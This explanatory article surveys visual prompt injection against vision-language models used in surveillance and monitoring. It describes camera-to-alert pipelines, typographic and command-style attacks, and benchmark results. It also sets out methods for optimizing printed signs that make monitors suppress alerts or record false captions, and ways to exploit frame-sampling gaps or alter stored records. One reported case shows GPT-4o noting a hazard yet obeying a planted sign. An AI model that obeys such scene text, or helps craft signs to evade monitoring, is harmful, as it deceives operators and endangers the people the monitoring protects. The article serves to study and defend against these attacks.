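# Visual prompt injection against AI surveillance and monitoring systems

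## How does a camera image become an alert and a record?

Visual prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that interpret images. Someone places text or imagery where a camera will capture it, and the model that processes the image treats that content as an instruction or as trusted information. The attack matters for monitoring systems because their cameras point at places where strangers come and go. Here, "monitoring system" means the whole chain of sensor, model, alert, stored record and human operator.

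Older surveillance software detects a fixed list of things, such as motion, a person or a vehicle. Newer systems use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and outputs text. The operator describes what to watch for in ordinary words, so nobody has to train a new detector for each new target. The drawback is that a component that reads and writes language now sits between the camera and the alarm.

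### Where such systems run in 2026

Owners of Nest cameras and doorbells can subscribe to Google's Advanced plan, which provides a written description of each recorded event in the 20 countries listed in *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. The app may now show "dog barking and digging in garden" where it used to show "animal detected". Subscribers also get a summary of the day each evening and can search their footage with questions such as "When did the dog walker come by?" Android Authority reported that early-access users can also describe almost any visible event and have it start a home automation.

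Cities use VLMs to look for neglected property. Cleveland and Dallas mount cameras on municipal vehicles and use software from the company City Detect to find problems such as high weeds, graffiti and dumped tires in the pictures. According to Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*, from a Harvard Kennedy School program, Cleveland's camera car had covered roughly 158,000 parcels by May 2026. Elizabeth Crowe, the city's technology chief, estimated that the same work would take 40 officers six months. Cleveland officials look at the pictures before anyone drives out to inspect. *Big Brother on Wheels* (Wright, 2026) reported that the Dallas cameras photographed more than 21,000 properties between April and early September, and that each property got a "blight score". The zip codes with the most flagged violations were mostly in the lower-income south of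 the city.

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that searches crime footage and passes promising frames to a police officer. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a kit of ready-made parts for warehouses and similar sites, and its documentation describes each step between camera and alert.

### One clip at a loading dock

Suppose a warehouse has one camera over its loading-dock door. Software cuts the video into two-minute clips and takes 16 frames from each, one every 8 seconds from start to end. A VLM receives the frames with the operator's prompt to describe the clip briefly and answer yes or no to whether a person came in through the door. The system stores the description as a caption. If the answer is yes and the time is between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., the system also alerts a guard. It therefore produces 720 captions a day, and 300 clips a night could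 trigger an alert.

The dock is invented, but each of its parts has a counterpart in a real product. In NVIDIA's *Real-Time VLM Microservice*, the software receives a live camera stream, decodes it and cuts it into segments. The worked examples use 60-second segments that overlap by 10 seconds, so a short event at a boundary still appears whole in one segment. According to NVIDIA's guide to the alert service, operators choose the prompt, segment length, resolution and frame rate.

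The next step is frame sampling, which passes only some of a video's frames to the model. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,600 in two minutes, and processing them all would take far too much computation. The dock's VLM gets 16 of them, under half a percent. Cavasin and colleagues took one frame per second. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, took one every two seconds from videos shorter than a minute, and 32 frames in all from any longer video. Google's *Gemini for Home*, an announcement for device makers, describes software on the camera that picks out key frames and sends them to the company's servers along with the video of the event. Whatever happens between sampled frames never reaches the model, and an intruder can exploit that gap without any injected text.

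### From pixels and words to one sequence

A VLM usually consists of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. LLaVA-1.5, one of the four models that Cavasin and colleagues tested, is built this way.

The encoder first cuts the picture into square patches. LLaVA-1.5's encoder uses patches 14 pixels on a side, so a 336-by-336-pixel picture becomes a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. For each patch, the encoder computes a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects what the patch shows and what surrounds it. The connecting network then converts each vector to the length and format of the vectors that represent words in the language model.

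Software splits the operator's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The image and the prompt are now both represented as vectors, and the software places them in a single row, with the image tokens first. The language model processes the whole row using a mechanism called attention, which lets each position draw information from the positions before it. The word "person" in the prompt can therefore pick up information from the image patches where a person stands. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token based on the row and what it has already written.

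At 576 image tokens per frame, the dock's 16 frames would come to 9,216 tokens, compared with perhaps 50 for the operator's prompt, so builders compress the video into fewer tokens. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Cameras*, allowed at most 448 frames and 14,336 video tokens per video, or 32 tokens per frame when a video reaches both limits. That is very little for a wide street view in which the person who matters may fill a small corner. NVIDIA's software has an option to drop redundant video tokens. According to NVIDIA's *Alert Verification*, this cut the model's response time on warehouse footage by about 20 percent and its accuracy by about 1 percent.

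### How a detector differs

For each object it finds, an object detector returns only a class name, the coordinates of a box around the object, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then applies the alert rules to this output. At the dock, the rule might be to raise an alert if a box labeled "person" with a score of at least 0.5 crosses the door line between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m.

A detector can miss a person or report one who is not there, but it cannot return a sentence such as "a staff member on shift collects a parcel", because its output has no place for one. The two kinds of model have become slightly more alike, since some detectors, including the Grounding DINO model in NVIDIA's kit, accept class names as free text from the operator, but these detectors still return boxes.

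Many systems use both a detector and a vision-language model (VLM). In the alert-verification design that NVIDIA documents, Grounding DINO looks for "person" at a threshold of 0.5, a rule engine turns the boxes into candidate alerts, and a VLM reviews the video of each candidate and answers yes or no. This review is meant to filter out false alarms, and running the VLM only when the detector has found something saves computing power. Running the VLM on the stream continuously takes more computing power but can pick up events that no detector class covers. The verification design creates a security risk because the VLM can mark an alert as false even when the detector has correctly found an intruder. Whether the guard learns of the intruder then depends on what the operator does with rejected alerts.

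Confidence also means something different in a VLM. Cavasin and colleagues computed it by averaging the probability of the most likely token at each step of the answer, which was seldom longer than five tokens. A high value means the model strongly favored the words it chose. It does not measure the probability that the frame shows a crime, and the team used it only to rank flagged frames for review.

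### Captions, digits and the alert rule

The operator's prompt determines what kind of answer the VLM gives. If asked to describe what is happening, the dock's VLM might return, "A truck backs up to the door. Two workers in yellow vests unload pallets." A free caption like this is easy to search, and a person can check it against the video, but software cannot easily turn it into an alarm.

At the other extreme, Borodin and colleagues asked the model for a single character, 1 if the clip showed deviant, abnormal or criminal behavior and 0 if it did not. A digit is fast to produce and easy to process, but it doesn't include the model's reason. If the dock's log held only a 0 for 2:14 a.m., nobody could tell from it whether the model had missed the person or had taken the person for an employee.

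NVIDIA's example prompt falls in between, asking for a line that reads "Anomaly Detected: Yes/No" and a brief reason. The sample code prints an alert only if the model's answer contains the exact string "Anomaly Detected: Yes", so an answer worded any other way triggers no alert.

A vaguely worded question can suppress alerts even without an attacker. VESSI's software counts every reply other than a clear yes or no as "Unclear", and an unclear reply raises no alert. When Cavasin and colleagues made the question slightly vaguer, asking LLaVA-1.5 whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, the model answered "uncertain" on 4,720 of 5,909 frames. Those frames, about four fifths of the footage, would raise no alert.

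The system also stores the caption for later use. NVIDIA's *Video Summarization Microservice* saves captions and their timestamps in a database. When someone later asks for a summary of a stream over a certain period, a language model writes it from those captions. Other AI agents can fetch captions by stream and time to answer questions, though NVIDIA still labels this function experimental. If the dock's manager asks on Monday whether anyone came in over the weekend, the answer may be based on 1,440 captions, without another check of the video. The stored captions are therefore also a target. VESSI keeps a fuller log, with the frame, its time in the source video, the question, the answer, the model and the confidence value, so that an officer can go back to the original footage.

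### Accuracy when nobody interferes

Experiments with attacks mean little without a baseline for the model's performance on clean footage, and that performance is mixed. The two most important measures are recall, the share of real events that the model flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

Borodin and colleagues tested models on UCF-Crime, a standard collection of real surveillance videos whose official test set has 140 abnormal clips and 150 normal ones. Their best model without extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reached 90 percent accuracy and 87 percent recall with a two-sentence prompt. Its recall fell to 30 percent with a longer prompt that included labeled examples. InternVL3-2B, a much smaller model, flagged 15 of the 140 abnormal clips at first. After training on similar footage, it flagged 120, with 98 percent precision.

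Missing 20 clips out of 140 is respectable on a benchmark but would be poor for a burglar alarm. The precision is also misleadingly high, because about half the test clips were abnormal, while abnormal events are very rare at a real dock. The tuned model raised a false alarm on one or two of every hundred normal clips. If that rate carried over to the dock, which is far from certain, the guard would get three to six false alerts every night and might soon stop reading them. NVIDIA warns in its release notes that the default alert prompt may cause false positives on some streams, and advises operators to make the prompt as specific as they can.

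Cavasin and colleagues set a harder task, in which the models had to judge single frames. They marked by hand which of 5,909 frames showed the crime, then compared these labels with the models' answers, averaged over three wordings of the question.

| Model | Flagged, of frames that show the crime | Flagged, of frames that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
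| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

InstructBLIP catches nearly all the relevant frames because it flags nearly every frame, relevant or not. Qwen2.5-VL is the model an operator could use, but it misses three quarters of the relevant frames. One flag per event is enough to bring in a human, and Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 67 percent of the crime videos and none in the rest. These are small models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

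It is hard to say how much better newer models are. Zhang and colleagues gave more recent models 1,000 surveillance videos to sort into ten kinds of event, where guessing would score 10 percent. General-purpose models scored between 44 and 59 percent, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 58. A model the team trained on surveillance video scored 76 percent. Naming the wrong kind of event is a less serious error than missing the event, so these scores are not rates of missed alarms. The comparison also includes none of the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

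All of these tests assume that nobody in front of the camera is trying to influence the result. Borodin and colleagues state that their setting is non-adversarial.

### Prompt injection and three kinds of attacker

Prompt injection means planting instructions in the material a model processes so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the operator. Most research has dealt with textual injection, where the instructions are in a web page, document or message. That requires a way to get text into the system, whereas visual injection only requires putting the instructions where the camera will see them.

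*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, *y* = *f*(*x*, *p*), where *x* is the picture, *p* the operator's prompt and *y* the answer. The attacker cannot change *f* or *p* and does not know *p*, but can change *x* by putting a printed object, such as a poster or a paper bag, where the camera will capture it. The attacker tries to choose printed words that push *y* toward the desired answer whatever the prompt is. Ling and colleagues also assume that the attacker has at most public information, such as the model's name, and cannot test attacks on the deployed system.

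Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. An operator cares more about the missed-event rate, the share of real events for which the whole monitoring system raises no alert. The two rates can differ considerably. Say a sign at the dock makes the VLM answer "no" on 90 percent of clips that show an intruder. If the intruder stays in view for two clips and the sign affects each clip independently, the system misses the entry 81 percent of the time. If the sign almost always has the same effect on both clips, the missed-event rate stays close to 90 percent. A second sensor on the door could lower the missed-event rate much further.

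What an attacker can do depends on where in the chain the attacker can reach, and three positions need separate treatment.

- A **scene attacker** can only place things in view: a sign on the wall, a printed shirt, a sticker on a crate. This takes no password and no technical access. It does have to work through the camera's lens, at whatever distance, angle and light the dock offers, and the object stays visible in the video for anyone who looks.
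- A **stream attacker** can alter the video between the camera and the model, for instance from inside the warehouse's network. Such a person has no need to persuade the VLM of anything. Last night's footage of an empty dock will do, and the VLM will describe it correctly.
- A **records attacker** can get at the database, and can delete the caption for 2:14 a.m., change its time or write a new one. The camera and the model may both have worked perfectly.

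A defense against one of these attackers may not work against another. Teaching the VLM to ignore written instructions does not stop a replayed video, and a log that exposes later edits does not help if the caption was false when the system wrote it. The scene attacker can cause this without touching the records, by using a sign that makes the system save a false caption to the database.

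## Why does a model believe or obey words it sees in the scene?

Words in view of the loading-dock camera can mislead the VLM in two ways. The model may treat them as evidence about the scene, such as "Maintenance" across the back of a jacket, and give them more weight than what the object looks like. Or it may treat them as a command, such as a poster with an order to answer "no", and follow them instead of the operator's instructions. Either error can lead to a missed alert, a wrong description or a false alarm.

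| Result at the dock | Words as evidence | Words as a command |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A tag identifies the figure in the doorway as a mannequin, and the VLM answers that no person came in. | A sign orders the answer "no", and the VLM gives it. |
| Wrong description | An intruder wears a courier firm's jacket, and the caption records a delivery. | A sign dictates a sentence about an empty dock, and the VLM writes it as the caption. |
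| False alarm | Wind blows a banner with a slogan about burglars past the door, and the VLM reports a burglar. | A sign orders the answer "yes", and the guard gets an alert for every clip of the night. |

The intruder in the courier's jacket still triggers an alert because the VLM still answers "yes", but the caption now gives the guard a reason to ignore the alert. The banner shows that text a model treats as evidence can mislead it even when nobody intends an attack. A filter that searches images for instructions would miss both the jacket and the banner.

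### Words as evidence

The best-known example dates from 2021, when OpenAI researchers were studying CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. They taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it to an apple, and CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, its confidence in this label was higher than its confidence had been for the bare apple. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it takes only pen and paper.

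*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) attributes CLIP's tendency to believe written words to some of its internal units, which respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and The Decoder reported that several dollar signs in a picture of a poodle were enough for CLIP to label it a piggy bank.

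CLIP learned by matching pictures to their captions. The caption of a shopfront photograph often repeats the name on the sign, so reading the sign helps. To classify a picture, CLIP turns the picture and each candidate phrase into vectors, then picks the phrase whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's vector, *v*. As a simplification, suppose that a picture of an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note has the vector *v* = *a*·(apple) + *b*·(iPod), where the vectors for the two phrases are at right angles and equally long. The fruit contributes *a* and the note contributes *b*. If *b* is larger than *a*, CLIP answers "iPod", and nothing in *v* records that one part came from a fruit and the other from handwriting.

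Many VLMs, including the LLaVA models, inherit the problem because they use a CLIP-type image encoder. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, traced part of it to certain attention heads, the parallel units that control how information passes between image patches. They ranked the heads by how strongly each drew on patches with text. Reducing the influence of the most text-focused heads made CLIP better at recognizing mislabeled objects, and switching such heads off made several VLMs answer more accurately, without retraining. This is good evidence that those heads help cause the error, but it doesn't settle the whole mechanism. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, questioned whether such models encode a word's meaning or mostly respond to the shapes of its letters.

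### Words as a command

In *y* = *f*(*x*, *p*), the operator intends the prompt *p* as the instruction and the picture *x* as the data, but nothing in *f* enforces that division. The language model computes its answer from a single sequence of vectors that holds both, and training has made it likely to follow instructions it finds in text. Users often want this, for instance when they photograph an exercise sheet and ask for help with it. Whether the model reports an instruction in the picture or carries it out depends on learned tendencies, which vary with the model and the wording.

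An early demonstration, now dated, appears in Daniel Timbrell's 2023 *The Beginner's Guide to Visual Prompt Injections*. The guide describes a test of GPT-4V, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to accept pictures. A person held up a sheet of paper with written instructions, and the model left that person out of its description. The guide's subtitle calls such tricks "invisibility cloaks". The result is striking but anecdotal, with no measured success rate.

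The clearest sign that a model has obeyed a command, rather than believed a false label, is an answer unrelated to the scene. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) put an instruction to say hello on a picture of a tiger and asked several models what the picture showed. Some replied with the greeting. In the main experiment, Zhu hid instructions to name the wrong breed in 500 photographs of cats and dogs. LLaVA-Next-72B gave the attacker's breed in 38 to 77 percent of cases, depending on how strongly the hidden text stood out.

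In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo photographs of everyday scenes to which they had added written instructions to output a fixed string. Twelve wordings in plainly visible text succeeded in 73 to 100 percent of trials. When the team disguised the text so that people would hardly notice it, the best success rate was 64 percent. But the model received only the picture, with no operator's prompt to follow instead, so a monitor with its own prompt may behave quite differently.

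Some models treat typed and pictured text differently. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) reports tests of four models on 1,000 harmful requests, given either as typed text or as pictures of text. GPT-4o complied with 36 percent of the typed requests and 8 percent of the pictured ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 47 and 22 percent. For Qwen3-VL-4B and Mistral-Large-3, the two rates were about the same. The text has to be legible, since very small type almost never worked and heavy blurring or similar damage cut success by 34 to 96 percent. The rates themselves don't carry over to monitors, because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests but not an order to describe an empty room.

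### Labels and orders side by side

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, compared the two mechanisms directly. They asked models whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated, then added two random words, a false label, or an order to give the false answer. The table shows how often the added text reversed a correct verdict on one of their two picture collections.

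| Model and error | Random words | False label | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 calls a real photo fake | 7% | 33% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 calls a fake real | 4% | 45% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 calls a real photo fake | 9% | 61% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 calls a fake real | 7% | 37% | 40% |

A bare label was often as effective as an order, and in one case far more effective. However, an order to answer "real" also contains the word "real" and may work partly as a label, so the comparison is imperfect.

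Written claims did not always change the models' verdicts. An invented file path that implied a picture was fake reversed 97 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct verdicts on real photographs, while a path that implied a picture was real reversed only 14 percent of its correct verdicts on fakes. In one answer that Lee and colleagues examined, the model described the claim of authenticity as misleading.

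These rates probably overstate the danger for a monitor, because AI-generated pictures are hard to spot. Without any added text, GPT-5.4 recognized 49 percent of the fakes and Claude Sonnet 5 recognized 42 percent. A few words can easily change the answer when the visual evidence is that weak, but a person standing in a lit doorway is much stronger evidence.

### What false text does to video models

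VisualTextTrap, a benchmark from April 2026, measures how models treat text in video as evidence. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) assembled its 6,057 samples from the existing collections LLaVA-Video, VideoMME and TemporalBench. Each sample pairs a video with a four-option multiple-choice question about actions, objects, positions or the order of events.

The samples have added text that contradicts the video, added text that matches it, or no added text. The text contains only statements, not instructions, and the team printed it on every frame without covering anything the model needed to see. In one clip, a baby elephant chases some ducks and falls over, but the text describes it jumping into water, which is also one of the wrong answers.

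Qi and colleagues also graded each contradiction on a five-level scale:

1. The text mentions a side detail that does not rule out the right answer.
2. It attaches an action or state to the wrong person or object.
3. It gives the right object a wrong property, such as its color.
4. It describes something incompatible with the scene, such as a cup on the floor when the cup is on the table.
5. It states the exact opposite of the right answer, such as left for right.

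The main results give the accuracy each model lost, in percentage points, when misleading text appeared.

| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.1 | 0.7 | 15.2 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 52.4 | 14.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.6 | 12.7 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63.2 | 13.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.5 | 19.3 | 49.8 |

The appendix reports much larger losses on VideoMME. Qwen3-VL-235B lost 41.8 points, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 35.6 (from 42.7 to 7.1 percent correct), and Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 15.3 (from 74.1 to 58.8 percent). Qi and colleagues do not explain why the two sets of figures differ. In both sets, every model lost accuracy and Gemini lost the least. But the sets differ on whether the largest Qwen model lost more than the smallest, so the 41.8-point drop is weak evidence on its own.

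Other results show more clearly that the text steered the answers rather than merely distracting the models. An accuracy of 7.1 percent is far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. If the text had no influence and the three wrong answers were equally tempting, about a third of errors would match the text. For Qwen3-VL-235B, 60 to 83 percent of errors matched it, depending on the collection. For Gemini, 29 to 46 percent did, which is about what chance would produce on two of the three collections.

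Blatant contradictions did not reduce the open-weight models' reliance on the text. As the conflict went from weak to strong, the share of Qwen3-VL-235B's errors that matched the text rose by 1 to 41 percent relative to its starting value, while Gemini's share fell by 10 to 32 percent.

False text misled models most in questions about time and least in questions about actions. Qi and colleagues suggest that models rely on the text because comparing distant frames is difficult. That is a problem for the dock, where the VLM has to tell whether someone is coming in or going out from frames 8 seconds apart.

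The attack is still easier in the benchmark than it would be at a real dock. The benchmark's text is sharp, appears in every frame and usually supports one of the available answers. A poster at a dock has to be legible from a distance and in poor light, and whoever hangs it has to guess what the model will be asked. That is not difficult, though, if the question is a yes-or-no one about intruders.

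### Does reasoning first help?

Prompting a VLM to reason step by step before answering barely helped in VisualTextTrap when the text in a video contradicted the scene. On these contradicted videos, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 27.8 to 29.5 percent on LLaVA-Video, from 28.4 to 29.0 on VideoMME and from 12.1 to 12.6 on TemporalBench. Its overall accuracy on LLaVA-Video rose from 29 to 51 percent, so the reasoning was useful for other samples. In the appendix's VideoMME figures, the gap between clean and contradicted videos was 47.9 points with reasoning and 35.6 without it.

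Lee and colleagues tested several models with and without reasoning, and the attacks succeeded more often with reasoning in 42 of 48 comparisons. On real photographs, a false label reversed 42 percent of Qwen3.8's correct verdicts when the model answered directly and 87 percent when it reasoned first. This may be because the model cites the label in its written reasoning and builds on it, but Lee and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the effect.

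*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) tested a reasoning prompt designed as a defense, with mixed results. On pictures with misleading words, the prompt raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-13B from 68 to 79 percent but lowered that of the 7B version from 74 to 71 percent. Operators should therefore not count on reasoning mode for protection.

### Are larger models easier to fool?

Zhu's 2025 test with tiger pictures suggests that reading text in an image and obeying it are separate abilities. Every model could report what the text said, including PaliGemma, which has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size). Only LLaVA-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed the order to say hello, and only the two GPT models obeyed a harder order to describe a cat instead. Zhu argues that obeying requires skill at following instructions,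 which grows with model size. The test was small and preliminary, and the models are now old.

Small models have since acquired that skill. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 at three sizes. An order reversed about 74 percent of correct verdicts at 4 billion parameters, 91 to 94 percent at 9 billion, and 86 to 98 percent at 27 billion. Susceptibility rose between the two smaller models and then showed no clear trend, while average accuracy on unaltered pictures rose with each size, from 70 to 75 to 84 percent.

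Larger models seem less likely to be misled by words placed beside ordinary objects. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, asking them to choose between the object and the word. With the words covered, every large model tested scored at least 97 percent. With the words visible, LLaVA scored 58 percent at both 7 and 13 billion parameters and 85 percent at 34 billion. Gemma 3 scored 58, 52 and 82 percent at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored 97 percent.

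The LLaVA models all use the same CLIP encoder, which scored only 34 percent by itself. A larger language model can evidently correct much of the encoder's error. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) had already reported that more powerful models were less susceptible, though still vulnerable.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. Zhu tested whether models obey words in the scene, which the small models of the time could not do. Westerhoff and colleagues tested whether a model keeps its identification of an object when a label contradicts it, which is easier for a model that recognizes the object with confidence. Lee and colleagues chose a question that even strong models often get wrong, so the models had little confidence to help them resist the text.

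VisualTextTrap fits this explanation. When a model already answered wrongly without added text, false text pushed it further toward the answer in the text. If the same holds for monitors, a sign at the dock would do the most harm at night or at a distance, when the camera shows the person poorly but the lettering is still large enough to read.

Parameter count is therefore a poor guide for a buyer. Training data can matter as much. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ten copies of one encoder design, each trained on a different dataset, and found that accuracy on the sticky-note pictures ranged from 68 to 92 percent. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

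Models no longer differ much in how well they read. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 VLMs and found that they read text in pictures almost perfectly but were poor at recognizing the style of its lettering, regardless of model size. This may partly explain why models believe or obey words in a scene. A guard trusts an engraved plate more than marker pen on cardboard, but a model that reads the words and misses much of their appearance has less evidence for judging whether to trust them.

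### Why the model cannot simply ignore text

A model that ignored all writing would be immune to labels and orders, but it would be a much worse monitor. At the dock, the name on a driver's jacket helps to show who came in, and the number plate shows which truck they drove. A guard can tell from the hazard sign on a leaking drum whether to go near it, and the label on a pallet may be the only way to know what left the building.

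Waseda and colleagues trained two LLaVA-1.5 models on pictures with misleading words until the models could name the objects correctly about 98 percent of the time. But the training taught them to disregard writing in general. On questions that required reading, with no attack present, accuracy fell from 49.5 to 30.3 percent for the 7B model and from 54.5 to 15.3 percent for the 13B model.

True text can also correct a model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues took 100 pictures that a detector called Ivy had misjudged and added text to each one ordering it to give the right answer. Ivy then judged 74 of them correctly. Random words corrected only 38, so the meaning of the text accounted for much of the improvement. The same reliance on text causes errors when the text is false, and the model often cannot distinguish true text from false text using the picture.

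A monitor needs to use text selectively, depending on the operator's question. The lettering on the jacket is the best evidence in the frame if the dock manager asks which courier firm visited on Saturday, but it should make no difference if the question is whether a person came through the door.

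## How well have printed signs worked in experiments?

Most results so far come from text that researchers typed onto digital pictures. Since late 2024, several teams have also put real signs in front of cameras, some without knowing what the operator had asked the model. The signs' success rates range from zero to 100 percent. Much of the variation comes from which model reads the sign and how large the lettering appears in the picture.

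### Searching for a sign that works

The test closest to surveillance is a search by drone. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked CloudTrack, which searches for an object the operator describes in words. The detector Grounding DINO first finds the cars in an aerial picture, and a VLM then checks whether one of them fits the description. NVIDIA's alert-verification design has the same two steps. In the experiment, the operator was looking for a Santa Cruz police patrol car, but the pictures, taken from a driving simulator, contained none. The attack succeeded if the VLM identified a civilian car with added lettering as the patrol car.

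The lettering raised how often GPT-4o made this mistake from 0 to 91 percent on pictures that were not used to design the attack. For InternVL2.5-8B, a much smaller open-weight model, the rate rose from 15 to 66.5 percent.

The team treated designing the lettering as an optimization problem. In the notation *y* = *f*(*x*, *p*), let *x*ᵢ + *s* be picture *i* with sign *s* in it, and *y*\* the answer the attacker wants. The search looks for a sign that gives *f*(*x*ᵢ + *s*, *p*) = *y*\* on as many of the attacker's pictures as possible. First, a language model proposes short phrases, receives the target VLM's responses and proposes more, producing a shortlist of ten. A second search then chooses a phrase from the shortlist and its colors together. It samples combinations at random, keeps those that fooled the VLM most often, and samples more heavily from similar ones in the next round.

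Burbano and colleagues assume a well-informed attacker who knows the operator's prompt and can query the same VLM beforehand, but can't access its internals. The attacker also knows the general scene, but not the exact picture the camera will take. Access to the model's internals would hardly have helped, since a version of the search with full access to InternVL did about as well.

| Task | Model | No sign, new pictures | Sign, pictures used in the search | Sign, new pictures |
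|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial search | GPT-4o | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Aerial search | InternVL | 15% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 73% | 71% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 22% | 66% | 52% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% | 82% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33% | 55% | 51% |

In the landing task, the sign succeeded if it made a drone choose a crowded roof when an empty one was available. In the driving task, it succeeded if it changed a car's next action in real street photographs. InternVL gave the attacker's answer on a third of the driving pictures even without a sign, so the column without a sign matters most for that model.

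The paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5 percent for the aerial task, and UC Santa Cruz's article *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* repeats it. That figure appears in none of the paper's result tables, where the highest rate for the task is 92.5 percent, and the paper's conclusion gives a maximum of 93. The article also gives 68.1 percent for drone landing, while the paper gives 72.8. These differences are small, and the rates on new pictures are a better guide to a real attack anyway.

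The aerial result also measures false identifications rather than missed events, because there was no real patrol car for the system to miss. In the example that Burbano and colleagues give, the lettering is a false label rather than a command, and it repeats the operator's description of the wanted car.

### Words matter more than colors

Burbano and colleagues then tested the effects of optimizing the wording and the colors separately. On the aerial task, GPT-4o never accepted the decoy when the sign had optimized colors but poor wording. It accepted the decoy in 87 percent of trials when the sign had wording from the shortlist in plain colors, such as black on white, and in 92 percent when the sign had both shortlisted wording and optimized colors. Colors made a larger difference on the landing task, where the rates were 6, 26 and 73 percent, in the same order.

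The comparison probably exaggerates both effects. For these two tasks, the team deliberately took the poor wording from cases where an older method had failed to find the best phrase. The middle figure covers every phrase on the shortlist, so some of the final gain may come from picking the best one. The basic finding still looks sound, so a guard cannot count on a malicious sign looking strange.

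In the older method, *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a picture, a question about it and the correct answer, and had it choose a misleading word and a natural-looking place to put the word. The attack raised GPT-4o's average rate of wrong answers from 15.8 to 33.8 percent, and that of three open models from 26 to 57 percent. Cao and colleagues also printed four of their designs and photographed them in real scenes. This showed that the attack can still work when printed, but four cases are too few to estimate a success rate. On the pictures used in CHAI's search, SceneTAP's success rate against GPT-4o was 77 percent in the aerial task but only 6 percent in the landing task.

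SceneTAP makes a new design for each picture. Burbano and colleagues tried the same approach with their own search on the landing task. Signs made for one picture fooled GPT-4o 84 percent of the time on that picture but 48 percent on new ones. A single sign made for many pictures fooled it 73 percent of the time on those pictures and 71 percent on new ones. Simulated rain did not stop the attack in the aerial task, where success fell to 80 percent with GPT-4o and rose to 76.5 percent with InternVL.

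### A printed sign in a corridor

In a physical test, the team put printed signs in a university hallway and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. A second robot car blocked the way, so the correct decision was to stop. The team varied the light and the positions of the car and the sign across trials. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to go ahead in 4.3 percent of trials. With a sign on the blocking car it did so in 87.8 percent, and with a sign off to the side in 92.5 percent. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4 percent without a sign to 54.3 percent with one on the car and 42.1 percent with one off to the side.

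The pictures without a sign also lacked the object that carried it, and the paper reports no trial with a blank or nonsense sign. It is therefore unclear how much of the change came from the words. In the digital tests by Lee and colleagues, orders worked better than random text of the same length and appearance, so the meaning of the words probably caused most of the change in the hallway too.

The paper includes GPT-4o's explanation of one decision. The model described the robot car ahead, read the sign on it, and noted that its own vehicle could hit walls or objects if it moved forward. It chose to move forward anyway because the sign was "suggesting it is safe to move forward". In a similar case from the street photographs, the model still identified the pedestrians but changed its decision from braking to turning left.

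So the model had written down the danger but given the sign more weight. One transcript cannot establish how often this happens, and a model's stated reasons may differ from the computation behind its answer. But if the same thing happened at the dock, the caption would correctly mention a person in the doorway and the answer would still be "no". An alert rule that checks only the answer would not send an alert.

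### Signs for an unknown question

An attacker at the dock probably doesn't know the operator's prompt, unless the operator kept a vendor's published example prompt. Ling and colleagues designed their attack for this situation. Their attacker knows the system's name ("Nova" in the tests) and roughly what it does. A language model writes many candidate texts for the sign, and a freely available VLM tries to read each one in pictures that show the sign at random sizes and positions. The attacker keeps the text that this VLM reads most reliably.

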